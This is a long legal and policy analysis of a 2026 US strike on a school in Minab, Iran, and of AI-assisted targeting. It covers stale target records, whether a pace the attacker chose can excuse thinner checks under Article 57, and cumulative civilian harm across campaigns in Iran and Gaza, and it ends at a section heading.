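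Central Command kept the report. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that analysts completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week, but by early July nobody had ordered the third, in which the DIA normally examines all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a strike of such importance. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay since April reflected failures going back years across several layers of the system.

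US officials have conceded little in public. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the incident "correlated with a US strike" but described the school as "an active IRGC base". Trump said in July that old intelligence or a US mistake was possible, but doubted that any report could be conclusive. Senators demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and Kaine asked Hegseth to explain by 14 August why the school had stayed on the list. In mid-October, Common Dreams reported in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) that the Pentagon intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since.

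### What is known about the role of AI

Klare reports that US officials have said the Pentagon relied on Maven in the Iran campaign. Officials have not said whether Maven handled the Minab entry. It may have placed the building on a list, suggested the missile, or done neither. Kaine refers to "preselected lists of targets" for the first strikes, so planners could have chosen the building before the war without a language model.

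The New York Times reported in March that investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs had caused the mistake. It added that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who attributed the mistake to people.

The evidence therefore supports the fairly firm conclusions that the underlying information was wrong before any current AI system could have used it and that the campaign used AI widely. It is plausible that AI carried this particular error from the database to the missile, but that is an inference from how the campaign worked in general.

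### Two minutes, thirty minutes or a day

What a reviewer could have found depends on the time available and the material they could open. Reading the entry and its alert takes less than two minutes and would have given the reviewer enough reason to send the file back, though it would not have revealed a school. With a recent satellite image beside the entry, the reviewer might have seen the playground markings in the same two minutes, but could have missed them if hurried. An image from 2013 would have supported the strike, because it would have shown a single compound.

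With thirty minutes, the reviewer could have compared images from 2013, 2016 and 2025 and noticed the fence, the separate entrance and the coloured walls. A search of public listings might then have found the school's name. This evidence would have raised serious doubt about whether the school was a military target, even though it would not have proved that the IRGC had stopped using the building. The strike should have waited until someone resolved that doubt.

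With a full day, the reviewer could have contacted the analysts responsible for the site, found the 2019 note, had a Persian speaker read the website and requested new imagery taken during school hours. The reviewer could also have re-examined the rest of the compound. Even if the base remained a lawful target, planners needed to know about the school next door to choose the weapons and the hour of attack. Listing a classroom as a military building also distorts the casualty estimate, because analysts will not count children they do not expect to be there.

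We have the benefit of hindsight: we know which building to check, while the reviewers had a long list. Still, the ten hypothetical reviewers could have spent half an hour on each of the roughly 1,000 targets struck on the first day and finished in a little over four days. Planners would have had more candidate targets than that, and the analysts had other urgent work, but they could have started with the fixed sites that carried a warning.

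### Relying on records known to be stale

Article 57 requires feasible verification, so an attack based on an old record should be assessed by whether the force had reason to doubt the record and a practicable way to check it. An entry for a runway may still be right after ten years, and a ban on attacks based on any intelligence past its review date would forbid many sound attacks.

Commanders have some reason to doubt a target if they know the database is poorly maintained, more if the entry carries a warning, and much more if an analyst has questioned in a note what the building is used for. If CNN's sources are right, commanders had at least the warnings. They also had practicable ways to check, since the target could not move and the United States has plenty of satellites. On those facts, approving the strike without a further check looks like a failure to take feasible precautions,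 even under the US view that customary law does not require "all" such precautions.

The commanders' best defence is that analysts had to deal first with the launchers and aircraft that could kill US troops. That order of work was sensible, but postponing updates to the lower-tier files was a reason to postpone striking those targets too. A planner might reply that surprise mattered and the base had to be hit in the first wave. That could justify some risk of error, but it hardly explains leaving a building on the list when a half-hour check in the preceding weeks could have alerted analysts to a problem.

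Woodcock and Dorsey go further and say that using information known to be outdated is arguably "reckless disregard towards civilian harm" and that, if commanders should have known of the danger, the strike may also have violated the principle of distinction. This is harder to establish, because a commander who saw the same alert on hundreds of entries may have treated it as routine and may never have heard of the 2019 note. The withheld investigation presumably contains evidence on who knew what.

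When knowledge is spread across an organisation, each individual could avoid responsibility while the state remains responsible. Under NATO's doctrine, decision-makers are also judged on facts they should reasonably have obtained, which would probably include a colleague's written doubt about a target. The duty of constant care is less settled, but it could plausibly cover maintaining the database long before anyone plans an attack.

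### Whether speed was the cause

Woodcock and Dorsey argue that Minab shows a structural fault, whether or not AI mistook a school for a base. Software preserves an outdated entry, combines it with other data and displays it in a way that makes its origin hard to trace. It also removes delays that they call friction and consider useful because they give people time to verify and question the information. The faster a force turns records into strikes, the more harm old errors can do before anyone finds them.

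One argument against blaming AI is that armed forces made this kind of mistake long before they had AI targeting software, as when NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Lawfare groups the Minab strike with earlier mistaken US strikes and blames a "deeply flawed decision-making process for target selection" rather than the use of AI. According to The Decoder, some US target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

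The history of the Minab entry mostly supports the reply. The error remained for about a decade when nobody was rushing, and someone who had noticed it could not get it corrected. A slower campaign using the same records could have hit the same school. If commanders did bypass the warnings to supply targets faster, speed mattered at the end, but the sources attribute that rush to pressure from Pentagon leaders. AI may have raised expectations of how many targets staff could deliver, though no public evidence shows that it did in this case.

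Woodcock and Dorsey are more persuasive about scale. Suppose one in 200 outdated entries now describes a civilian building. A force that strikes 50 outdated entries in a week will probably not hit a civilian building, but one that strikes 1,000 at the same error rate should expect to hit five. The second force also has less time to learn from its first mistake. Cohen's sources said Central Command had given only a handful of officers access to the investigators' interviews, although the interviews could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes.

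Having a person approve each strike does not solve this, because the person may see only the faulty entry. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare target entries automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. That might well have flagged a school with its own website and business listing, but it would help less with a clinic that opened last month in someone's house.

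## Whether a pace the attacker chose can excuse a thinner check

If CNN's sources are right about Minab, officers bypassed the warnings on old target entries while Pentagon leaders were pressing them for more targets, so the time pressure did not come from Iran. Article 57 requires only feasible checks, and feasibility depends partly on the time available, so a force in this position could argue that it did everything its schedule allowed. Lawyers disagree about whether a force can use that defence when it set the schedule itself.

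### The argument against the excuse

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) takes the stricter view that a party's "deliberate compression of the time available" for verifying targets and assessing civilian harm cannot excuse a failure to take the precautions that IHL requires. Read literally, this settles little, because nobody claims that an attacker may skip a required precaution. The dispute is over whether IHL requires less when the attacker caused the shortage of time. Three premises support the view that it does not.

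One argument is that the duties cover the decision about pace as well as the decision about each target. The duty of constant care gives this some support, since it applies to military operations as a whole, but on the modest reading of that duty, a commander who considered the danger to civilians and chose a fast pace anyway would have complied. The wording of Article 57 gives firmer support, because it covers those who plan attacks, and a headquarters that orders 300 strikes by morning is planning attacks. Wolf quotes the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor. The committee wrote that a commander "must set up an effective intelligence gathering system" to evaluate potential targets, which nobody can do in the ten minutes before a strike.

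The next premise is that waiting is itself a precaution. Article 57 requires attackers to suspend an attack in some circumstances. Ezekannagha, an artillery officer and law student, notes in the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026) that the US law of war manual lists gathering more information, which takes time, among the ways to verify a target. Stewart and Hinds, advisers to the ICRC, recommend tactical patience in *Algorithms of War* (2023) because a faster pace of decisions creates additional risks for civilians.

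Waiting can also have military disadvantages. Wolf counts delay among the disadvantages that a state may consider, and regards a precaution as feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs them. Suppose the ten hypothetical reviewers have 300 houses to check before tonight's strikes. At half an hour per house, they can finish 240 in a 12-hour shift, which leaves 60 for tomorrow. Whether half-hour checks are feasible then depends on what the force would lose by striking those 60 houses a day later.

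The last premise is that a standard protects no one if the attacker can lower it at will. If a shortage of time that the attacker created counted in full, a force that scheduled 1,000 strikes a day would owe each target less care than a force with the same staff that scheduled 100, so it could reduce its duties by attacking more. Similarly, a driver who speeds can't excuse a collision by saying there was too little time to brake. The comparison is imperfect because speeding is already unlawful, while bombing at a fast pace is not.

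### The argument that speed counts

Defenders of a fast pace can point out that the definition of "feasible" includes military considerations, and speed is often one of them. Artillery that fires and then moves may be gone within minutes, and the first part of Ezekannagha's article describes how AI could shorten the US Army's response. A force that destroys an enemy's radars in one night may also protect its pilots for the rest of the war. In 2021 a US Army general predicted that opportunities to gather people around a map and discuss whether an action is legal would become "few and far between", according to Breaking Defense.

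IHL also does not limit the number of strikes. If an enemy has 5,000 military objectives, all of them are lawful targets, and no rule requires the attacker to spread the strikes over a year.

The law judges each attack by the standard of a reasonable commander. A captain who receives a file at 3.50 for a strike at 4.00 did not choose the pace. According to the US manual, as Ezekannagha quotes it, "the time available to make decisions and to take precautions" affects how commanders apply proportionality.

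In the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), Schmitt applies similar reasoning to Israel's software, though he disclaims first-hand knowledge of how the army used it. He argues that criticism of the reported 20-second checks isolates one step from a longer process, and that a fair assessment would require knowing how Lavender produced its output and what other people checked afterwards. He adds that whether the process was reasonable depends partly on the tempo of the battle and the time-sensitivity of the target. Two Israeli legal scholars, Mimran and Dahan, likewise argue that separate operational, legal and intelligence reviews follow the software's suggestion, according to the Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024).

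Later reviews can make up for a 20-second check only if a reviewer checks again whether the person is a fighter. An officer who estimates how many neighbours a bomb would kill isn't checking that. Schmitt also accepts the army's disputed description of Lavender as a database.

Schmitt's analysis gives less support to thin checks than the remark about 20 seconds suggests. Schmitt treats tempo as a fact about the battle and does not discuss who set it. He writes that an analyst can verify a rocket launcher very quickly, but that verifying a person who may be taking part in hostilities and is not in a firefight demands "far greater effort". He is also especially troubled by reports that analysts accepted the software's output without further assessment.

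Bo and Dorsey (2024) argue in *The 'Need' for Speed* that people cannot carry out the precautions if they have no time to examine a target in depth, whether or not they use AI. Elliott, another lawyer in the Lieber Institute's survey, finds it implausible that anyone could make dispassionate legal decisions at the reported pace amid national "trauma and fury". Both criticisms rest on disputed testimony about Gaza. If the testimony is accurate, the lack of time was a reason to postpone the strikes.

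### What the force would lose by waiting

Judging the captain and the headquarters separately resolves much of the disagreement. The captain had ten minutes and should answer for how well they were used, including whether to ask for a postponement. The headquarters chose four o'clock and should answer for whether the strike had to happen then. The state is responsible for both decisions. Ezekannagha makes the related point that a force that fails to maintain the procedures built into its targeting software risks "systemic noncompliance", even if each commander acts in good faith.

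Under Wolf's test, what would be lost by waiting also matters more than who created the time pressure. Something usually would be lost if the enemy set the deadline, but an attacker that set its own may lose nothing by waiting, as when a headquarters wants a certain number of strikes by Friday. Surprise is a better reason for haste, but it often justifies striking the targets at the same time more than it justifies checking them quickly. The force with 300 houses could check them all over two days and then strike them in one night, with a last look at each to make sure nothing had changed.

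Wolf adds that a force may omit a precaution as militarily too burdensome only if the attack would still satisfy the basic rules of distinction and proportionality. Lack of time can therefore excuse attacking without a photograph, but not attacking someone the force has no reasonable grounds to think is a fighter. Verification must also come before the proportionality assessment, as Sari notes, so a force that cuts verification short weakens that assessment too.

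### A launcher, a headquarters and a man asleep

Suppose a drone crew sees men aim a loaded missile launcher at a town. The missile will land within half an hour. The crew can recognise the launcher by sight, and it is a military objective by nature, so a check of a minute or two may be enough. Both arguments lead to the same answer here. Ezekannagha holds that the law tolerates reduced precautions when a force responds to enemy fire, as long as commanders judge in good faith. But the launcher can move, so a commander who fires at its last known position ten minutes later must have good reason to think it is still there. The commander must also consider who lives nearby.

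The second target is a headquarters that has occupied the same concrete building for years. Its staff can leave, so surprise may matter a great deal on the first night of a war. An attacker that chooses when the war starts can do most of the checking in the preceding weeks and leave only a last look for that night. Ezekannagha writes that attackers are legally expected to do more in deliberate targeting because more validation is feasible. A state that has just been invaded has a better excuse for a thinner check, since it had no such weeks and the headquarters may be directing the assault. That excuse is weaker by the third week of the war. An hour's delay may still do serious harm if the headquarters is directing a battle, but analysts have had time to work on the file.

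The third target is a man whom software has scored highly as a suspected junior fighter. At two in the morning, his phone is at home, where his family is asleep. Waiting has some military disadvantage, because he may be in a tunnel tomorrow and harder to find. But he may not be a fighter, someone else may have the phone, and the strike would probably kill his children either way. Unless intelligence shows that he is about to take part in an attack, the force can feasibly read the messages behind the score and look for a chance to strike him away from the house. Schmitt's remark about far greater effort fits this case closely.

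A planner could answer that one junior fighter hardly matters, but that killing 3,000 in a week might break the group before it could reorganise. This is a real military consideration, and the definition of "feasible" doesn't limit such considerations to a single strike. However, the danger to civilians also grows with the list. If one name in ten is wrong, 300 of the 3,000 are not fighters, and many of the actual fighters live with their families. The delay would also be short. At half an hour per name, 200 reviewers could check the whole list in seven and a half hours. The planner would have to explain why the operation couldn't wait that long, or why the force couldn't spare the reviewers.

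### Whether the standard can move

If fast targeting becomes normal, it may change what lawyers regard as reasonable. Woodcock and Dorsey warn that a high tempo could shift the baseline for judging commanders, and so change what counts as "feasible precautions" and "excessive" harm. A commander who spends two minutes assessing a house would look careless if colleagues spent thirty, but not if they also spent two. Woodcock and Dorsey describe this as a risk and do not claim that the law has already changed.

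The Harvard law professor Modirzadeh (2025) sees a more deliberate effort by lawyers preparing for large-scale combat operations. According to Modirzadeh, they interpret the law of armed conflict, rather than reject it, so that commanders could comply with it in a fast and possibly existential war. This work can fairly be defended as prudent planning where the lawyers remove restrictions that were only ever policy, such as a casualty limit of zero. That defence is much less convincing where they reduce what Article 57 or the matching customary rule requires.

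A common practice can still be unreasonable, so a court could find that every force in a war failed to check its targets adequately. Customary law changes when states accept a new practice as law, and what they say in their defence is evidence of what they accept. The IDF does not claim that a 20-second check is enough for a suspect at home. It says it requires individual assessment, which supports the older standard even if some officers ignored that requirement.

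Shoker and Dorsey, who criticize AI targeting, argue that technology can raise the standard an attacker must meet by making further precautions feasible. Schmitt, who defends the Israeli systems in principle, thinks it is at least arguable that failing to use them would sometimes breach the duty to take precautions. Ezekannagha says the law does not require any particular technology, but asks whether a commander who ignores a system already in service has assessed the available information in good faith.

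Schmitt agrees with Shoker and Dorsey on more than one might expect, but they draw different duties from that shared ground. Schmitt's point would require a force to consult the software, while Shoker and Dorsey's would also require the force to use the added capacity to understand the danger to civilians before speeding up its attacks. Suppose analysts used to spend 120 minutes assembling a file and 15 checking it, and software cuts the assembly to 15. If they triple the check to 45 minutes, each file takes an hour and they still complete more than twice as many as before, compared with four and a half times as many if they keep the check at 15 minutes.

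The second choice may be lawful when the targets are tanks. When they are houses, the force would have trouble arguing that it lacked time, because the software had just saved it 105 minutes per file. Any commander who praises AI for saving time, as Admiral Cooper did during the Iran war, faces the same difficulty.

### Which conclusion needs a new reading of the law

Accepted law already supports requiring a force to make any useful check it can make with little military disadvantage, even if it has to wait. This follows from the ordinary meaning of "feasible", and it should hold under the US view too. The rule covers a strike on the man asleep at home and most strikes on fixed headquarters. Applying it doesn't require deciding whether the attacker is to blame for the shortage of time.

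A rule that a pace the attacker chose can never excuse a thinner check would require a new reading of the law. It would treat a surprise attack that shortens a war the same as a rush to meet a quota, even though the definition of "feasible" includes military considerations. A general duty to limit strikes to the number reviewers can handle would also go beyond settled law. The most plausible basis for such a duty is the obligation to take constant care, but states have not agreed that it requires this.

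### Scale as evidence

The number of strikes does not by itself make any of them unlawful. A force could destroy 1,000 tanks in open desert in a day after verifying each one. Wolf suggests that a method may amount to an indiscriminate attack if it wrongly marks an extremely high share of civilians and reviewers do not correct its errors. But that depends on the error rate, and would be as true of ten strikes as of 10,000. Whether the total harm to civilians can be unlawful in its own right is a separate question.

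The scale of a campaign is evidence about whether people carried out their duties, but how strong that evidence is depends on what else is known. Shoker and Dorsey report that US forces carried out more strikes in 100 hours in Iran than in the first six months of the campaign against the Islamic State. Many of the target files may have been ready before the war, so that comparison alone can't show that anyone skipped a check.

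Staffing figures and the age of the files can make the inference very strong. Suppose a force strikes 600 newly nominated houses in a day and has five reviewers who each work 12 hours. That gives them an average of six minutes per house. If reading the intercepted messages behind a nomination takes 20 minutes, they can have read them for at most 180 houses, which leaves at least 420 for which they did not. The force might still show that the messages were irrelevant to some houses or that another team had read them, and it holds the records that would prove this.

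## Civilian harm added up over a whole campaign

A force can follow the proportionality rule in every strike and still kill thousands of civilians, because the rule applies to each attack separately. Lubell and Cohen (2020), in *Strategic Proportionality*, describe a gap between two bodies of law. IHL regulates each attack, and the law on resort to force regulates the decision to go to war, but neither clearly limits the deaths that accumulate during the war. In their account, Israel argued after earlier operations in Gaza that IHL does not require it to assess total casualties as long as it can justify the casualties of each operation.

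### A thousand strikes that each pass

Suppose an armed group keeps 18,000 rockets in 1,000 stores, with 18 in each, and planners expect a strike on any store to kill three civilians. Eighteen rockets could easily kill more than three people, so a reasonable commander might approve the first strike. The same reasoning applies to every other store. The force destroys all the rockets and kills 3,000 civilians, but the rule never requires anyone to consider whether destroying the rockets was worth that many lives.

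A campaign's total civilian harm may be excessive even if no single strike's harm was. The rule forbids only excessive harm, which Schmitt reads as a significant imbalance, so a strike can be lawful even if its harm somewhat outweighs its advantage. If harm and advantage simply add up, 1,000 strikes whose advantage outweighs their harm also have more advantage than harm in total. But if the harm is slightly greater in every strike, the total difference can be very large.

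Advantage often doesn't add up evenly either. Suppose instead that the stores differ in size and the force strikes the largest first.

| Strikes | Rockets per store | Rockets destroyed | Civilian deaths | Deaths per 1,000 rockets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 600 | 60 |
| Next 300 | 20 | 6,000 | 900 | 150 |
| Last 500 | 4 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 750 |

The last 500 strikes cause half the deaths and destroy a ninth of the rockets. The ordinary rule can deal with this if someone weighs three deaths against four rockets for each strike. But all the stores belong to the same target category and have the same casualty estimate, so they would all pass a check against the category and a casualty allowance. Later strikes don't always bring less advantage. Destroying the last of the five relay stations in the earlier example brings most of the benefit.

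The harm can also grow from one strike to the next. A bomb that buries ten residents may kill three of them while ambulances are running and a hospital has beds, but six once the hospital has closed. Families who have lost their homes crowd into the buildings that remain, so the next bomb hits a fuller building. Lubell and Cohen note growing acceptance that planners must count long-term and indirect effects if they can reasonably expect them. On that view, a strike late in a campaign can be unlawful even though an identical strike on the first day was lawful.

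Several strikes can together cause harm that none of them would cause alone. Suppose a town needs six of its ten water pumps, and five officers each approve a strike that will put a different pump out of action. Each officer expects nine pumps to keep working, but the five strikes leave the town with five, one fewer than it needs. If the military advantages of the strikes do not depend on one another, Gillard's test treats them as five separate attacks, even though the harm from each depends on the others. Each officer would have to count the water shortage if they knew about the other four strikes, but without that knowledge they would have no reason to expect one.

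### What existing law says about totals

The Kupreškić judgment of the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY, 2000) contains the best-known judicial remark on cumulative harm. It concerns repeated attacks that mostly fall into a "grey area between indisputable legality and unlawfulness". Even if no single attack clearly breached Article 57, the judges thought it might be justified to find that their cumulative effect was unlawful. They relied on the Martens clause, which first appeared in an 1899 treaty and keeps people under the protection of the "laws of humanity" where the written rules are incomplete. The judges used the clause to interpret vague rules in a way that narrows the attacker's discretion, and did not regard it as a separate source of law.

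The remark fits the thousand small deficits well, but it doesn't cover 1,000 strikes that are all clearly lawful. It also has limited authority, because the defendants faced charges of murder, persecution and inhumane acts, and the judges mentioned repeated attacks only as an example of how to use the clause.

The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing called the remark "progressive" and its practical importance somewhat ambiguous. It thought that lawful attacks do not become a crime merely because there are many of them. The committee was advising a prosecutor on whether to open criminal investigations, so its view leaves open whether a state might break the law without any individual committing a crime. It read Kupreškić as calling for a comparison of all the civilian victims with the goals of the campaign, a broader test than the judges had described.

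The committee did treat the campaign's totals as evidence of how NATO had fought. NATO flew 10,484 strike sorties and killed about 500 civilians, or roughly one for every 21 sorties, and the committee concluded that these figures did not suggest a campaign aimed at causing substantial civilian casualties. Human Rights Watch had found that almost two-thirds of the deaths came from 12 of the 90 deadly incidents it documented, few enough for lawyers to examine one by one.

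The duty of constant care is another basis for considering total harm. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin argues in Just Security's *Cumulative Civilian Harm in Gaza* (2025) that it requires commanders to know what a population has already suffered before they launch another attack. Her main example is displacement. An order to leave a combat zone can be lawful, but each further order reaches people who have less food, less money and fewer safe places to go. Lawyers who assess each order separately will miss this cumulative effect. Ní Aoláin, who sits on the advisory board of a research group developing the idea, concedes that targeting assessments do not currently account for the effect of successive attacks. Even if her reading is right, the duty gives commanders a reason to consider the running total but does not set a maximum.

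Lawrence Hill-Cawthorne also argues in a 2025 working paper that the law must take account of civilian harm accumulated over a conflict. Diamond and van Benthem (2026) summarise the reasoning in *Protections against cumulative mental harm under international humanitarian law*. If the law ignored this total harm, military necessity could weaken the protection of civilians too far, and the law could end up excusing what states do more than restraining it. Hill-Cawthorne accepts that the opposite view is not plainly contrary to the law. These are reasons to prefer one reading of unsettled law, and they would carry more weight if states had endorsed that reading.

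The law on resort to force requires force used in self-defence to be necessary and proportionate. Lubell and Cohen explain the difference with the example of a police officer who can stop a fleeing driver only by shooting. The shot may be necessary, but it is grossly disproportionate to a traffic offence. Lawyers disagree about whether to compare force in war with the attack that provoked it or with the legitimate aim of the defence, which could be to repel that attack or to prevent further ones. They also disagree about whether the proportionality limit continues to apply. Yoram Dinstein, whose textbook Lubell and Cohen quote, holds that once a war is raging, the defender may go on to destroy the enemy's army regardless of proportionality.

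### Strategic proportionality

Lubell and Cohen propose a separate principle under which the overall harm a party anticipates must not outweigh its legitimate strategic aims. It would bind states and armed groups in every kind of armed conflict, whoever started the fighting, until the fighting ended. They offer it "at least as *lex ferenda*", meaning law that ought to be developed, and acknowledge that it is hard to show that the principle is already binding.

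The duty would fall on political leaders and the high command. An officer who approves the strike on the last rocket store would answer for that strike but not for the 3,000 deaths. Leaders would make the assessment when they first resort to force and again when they approve new targeting policies, new "target banks" or weapons that greatly change the likely harm. They would repeat it throughout the war, at the meetings where they already discuss its aims and consequences. Under this proposal, the reported Israeli decision in October 2023 to pursue junior operatives as well as senior ones would have required leaders to estimate the harm to civilians from the whole policy.

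Lubell and Cohen point out that states often end wars without winning, and treat this as evidence that states already accept limits of this kind. The United States left Vietnam in 1973, and Israel left Lebanon in 2000 without achieving most of its goals. This is weak evidence of a legal duty, because governments also leave wars when their own soldiers are dying and voters object. Official statements that condemn a whole operation as "disproportionate", such as the European Union's criticism of Israel's use of force in Lebanon in 2006, are more relevant. But Lubell and Cohen write that states usually make declarations about the use of force for political ends, without meaning to state the law.

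The greatest difficulty with the proposal is that the result depends on which aim a government claims. A government that wants to stop rocket fire has a fairly limited aim to weigh against 3,000 deaths. If it says it is fighting for national survival, almost no total will seem too high. Lubell and Cohen's test counts more harm than the ordinary rule does, but it would also let a party justify that harm by effects on its own population, such as the fear of bombardment and the economic cost of the war, which the ordinary rule does not treat as military advantage.

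### Mental harm and research on accumulated harm

Diamond and van Benthem look for protection in existing law. They define cumulative mental harm as damage to mental health caused by several actions in a military operation, whether or not those actions are connected. A child who hears bombing every night and has to move house four times may develop post-traumatic stress disorder even if no single strike would have caused it. They cite a World Health Organization estimate that 22% of people who have lived through conflict in the previous ten years have depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder or schizophrenia.

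Diamond and van Benthem examine three duties: the general protection of civilians against the dangers of military operations, constant care, and the proportionality rule. The first two are better suited to cumulative harm because they apply to "military operations", a broader term than "attacks". The term includes ordering people to leave an area and closing an aid centre before fighting, which can both add to the harm without being attacks. Diamond and van Benthem conclude that the parties to a conflict must set up a framework for putting these protections into practice.

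War inevitably causes fear, so they focus on disorders that doctors can diagnose and that earlier studies of trauma make foreseeable. They acknowledge that this may misrepresent how people in some cultures experience distress. Planners could estimate this harm for a district or a city, though probably not for one strike. Lubell and Cohen note that armed forces lack tools for including mental harm when they assess an individual attack.

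A research project described by Georgetown Law studies accumulated harm of all kinds. Since 2023, its researchers and their partners at Oxford, Essex, Duke and the Israel Democracy Institute have been interviewing current and former senior decision-makers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel to find out whether leaders consider accumulated harm "despite the absence of a formal legal requirement". The team is also building a public database of state practice, which could supply some of the evidence that Lubell and Cohen lack. But the team says it is collecting the material to make the case for considering such harm, so readers should check whether the database also includes cases in which leaders ignored it.

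### Objections to a campaign-wide test

A test of total civilian harm could excuse excessive strikes by averaging them with less harmful ones. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 strikes kill no civilians and the other 100 kill 30 each. The total is still 3,000 and the average is still three, but some of those 100 strikes may have been plainly excessive. Lubell and Cohen reply that every attack would still have to pass the ordinary proportionality rule, so a low total could not make an excessive strike lawful. This answers the legal objection, but in practice staff might treat a low running total as permission for further deaths, as one US team reportedly did with its casualty limit of ten.

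Another objection is that the law on resort to force already sets such a limit. Lubell and Cohen agree that scholars such as Judith Gardam and Kenneth Watkin have found a similar one there. For a war of self-defence between states, the dispute is then partly about which body of law the limit belongs to. The existing law is less help when a state fights an armed group inside its own borders, since lawyers generally assume that states need no self-defence claim to use force there. It also gives little guidance about a state with no valid claim of self-defence, because that state's first strike and every later one are unlawful. Even in a war of self-defence, the aim may be too open-ended to measure civilian harm against. Kress, in *At the Outer Limits of the Right of Self-Defence and Beyond*, notes that Israel's letters to the United Nations on 7 October 2023 did not expressly invoke the right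 of self-defence in the UN Charter. In them, Israel announced that it would act "in any way necessary" to protect its citizens and sovereignty.

Commanders may also be unable to measure total civilian harm while the war continues, but their staff could add up the military's own casualty estimates without waiting for anyone to search the rubble. The sum would be incomplete, because analysts using the US method clear many strikes without producing a casualty figure. But a high command doesn't need an exact figure to recognise that deaths have reached the thousands. Lubell and Cohen make a similar point about subjectivity. They argue that the ordinary rule is also hard to apply in close cases, yet still helps to identify extreme ones.

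### What the counts in Gaza and Iran can show

Most published totals for Gaza come from its Health Ministry, which is part of the territory's Hamas-run government. Ní Aoláin cites the ministry's count of 54,084 dead by 28 May 2025, including 8,304 women and 15,613 children. *Ros Atkins on... Israel's war in Gaza and proportionality* reports a later total of more than 64,500 dead, almost half of them women and children. Neither figure covers the whole war.

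The ministry's totals include fighters. Women and children made up 44% of the dead in the May count, which gives a rough lower limit for the share of civilians, because many of the men were civilians too. The totals also leave out most people who died of disease or deprivation, although those deaths are among the clearest examples of accumulated harm. Critics question the figures because of who runs the ministry, but Ní Aoláin writes that many authorities think the figures are too low. Atkins quotes Prime Minister Netanyahu as saying that Israel's commitment to international law is "unwavering". That claim can't be refuted from a total alone, because a total doesn't show how much civilian harm commanders expected from each strike or what military advantage they hoped to gain.

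Several organisations counted deaths in Iran during roughly the first 40 days of the war, before the bombing paused on 8 April 2026. Wikipedia's *Casualties of the 2026 Iran war* gives the breakdown by HRANA, the news agency of the group Human Rights Activists in Iran, and Airwars reports the same civilian total, crediting HRANA. The Kurdish rights group Hengaw published its own count in *At least 7,650 killed in 40 days of war, including 1,030 civilians* (2026). An official at Iran's Foundation of Martyrs and Veterans Affairs gave a third count, according to Antiwar.com's *Iran Says Nearly Half of Iranians Killed by US-Israeli Bombing Campaign Were Civilians*.

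| Count | Civilians killed | All deaths |
|---|---|---|
| HRANA, to 7 April | 1,701, with another 714 people unclassified | 3,636 |
| Hengaw, 40 days | 1,030 | at least 7,650 |
| Foundation of Martyrs | 1,460 | at least 3,468 |

NIAC (2026), an Iranian American advocacy group, found estimates of civilian deaths ranging from 1,030 to 2,362. It attributes the uncertainty to Iran's internet shutdown, limits on journalists and satellite images, and the condition of the bodies, about 40% of which nobody could identify at first. Counts of military deaths differ even more. Hengaw's figures imply more than 6,600 deaths among people it did not count as civilians. HRANA recorded 1,221 military deaths, or 1,935 if everyone it could not classify was in the military. For a campaign-wide test, military advantage would therefore be hard to measure as well as civilian harm, although killing soldiers is only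 part of that advantage.

Airwars used a different method, counting incidents. Its *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (2026) reports at least 130 incidents of civilian harm by 23 March. In June, Airwars (2026) released findings on 1,000 incidents across 14 countries. Incident counts can help investigators find the strikes that deserve individual examination, while death counts show the scale of the harm.

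The 40-day totals are no longer complete. AlaaElDin and Singh (2026), in *Iran war escalation raises concern over civilian death toll*, cite Iran's health minister as saying that new US strikes at the start of September killed 18 people. The Iranian Red Crescent said four people died at a wedding.

Civilian deaths can look low per strike and still add up to a large total in a single day. Human Rights Activists in Iran's *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (2026) records that almost 400 strikes on 9 March killed at least 252 civilians. That is about 0.6 deaths per strike, which would look low in most files on individual strikes. The average may again hide a few very deadly strikes. The 157 deaths at the Minab school equal about 9% of HRANA's civilian total for the 40 days, but they resulted from a mistake about the target, so they don't show how harm adds up over many lawful strikes.

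### What faster target production adds

Earlier wars in Gaza slowed when targets ran short, which also limited the total harm, though no rule required that limit. Software can remove it. If a force strikes its most valuable targets first and the software keeps supplying more, the later targets will often be worth less. If the Israeli officers' accounts are accurate, the army in 2023 also pursued less important people and allowed more civilian deaths for each, so a typical strike was permitted to cause more harm for less expected advantage.

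Harm per strike may not always grow during a campaign. In Iran, HRANA's parent group had recorded 1,443 civilian deaths by 23 March, about 60 a day. HRANA's total rose by only 258 over the next 15 days, or 17 a day, although US forces struck nearly 300 targets a day on average in the four weeks after 11 March. The daily count may have fallen because people left the most dangerous areas, the targets changed, or researchers had not yet verified the later deaths. The counts also do not show whether hospitals and water supplies were failing, and many deaths from such damage would come later.

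When targets are produced faster, more officers also approve strikes at the same time, as in the example of the five pumps. Each officer sees the casualty estimate for one target, and each damage report covers one strike. NATO's doctrine calls for casualty tracking but doesn't require anyone to weigh the running total against what the campaign has achieved. A casualty allowance doesn't require this either, and it resets with every strike.

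Even a force that did this would be working with old figures, because investigators need time to reach a site, identify the dead and establish who was a civilian. If a reliable count took a month, a force striking at the average US pace in Iran of 342 targets a day would hit more than 10,000 further targets before receiving it.

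## The argument that AI increases scrutiny of each target

A force can produce targets faster without checking each one less carefully. The software that adds targets to a list can also search for civilians near each address, and it can collect in minutes evidence that analysts used to spend most of an hour finding. Supporters argue that commanders therefore know more about each target than before, and that their staff have more time to think about it.

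### The case for the software

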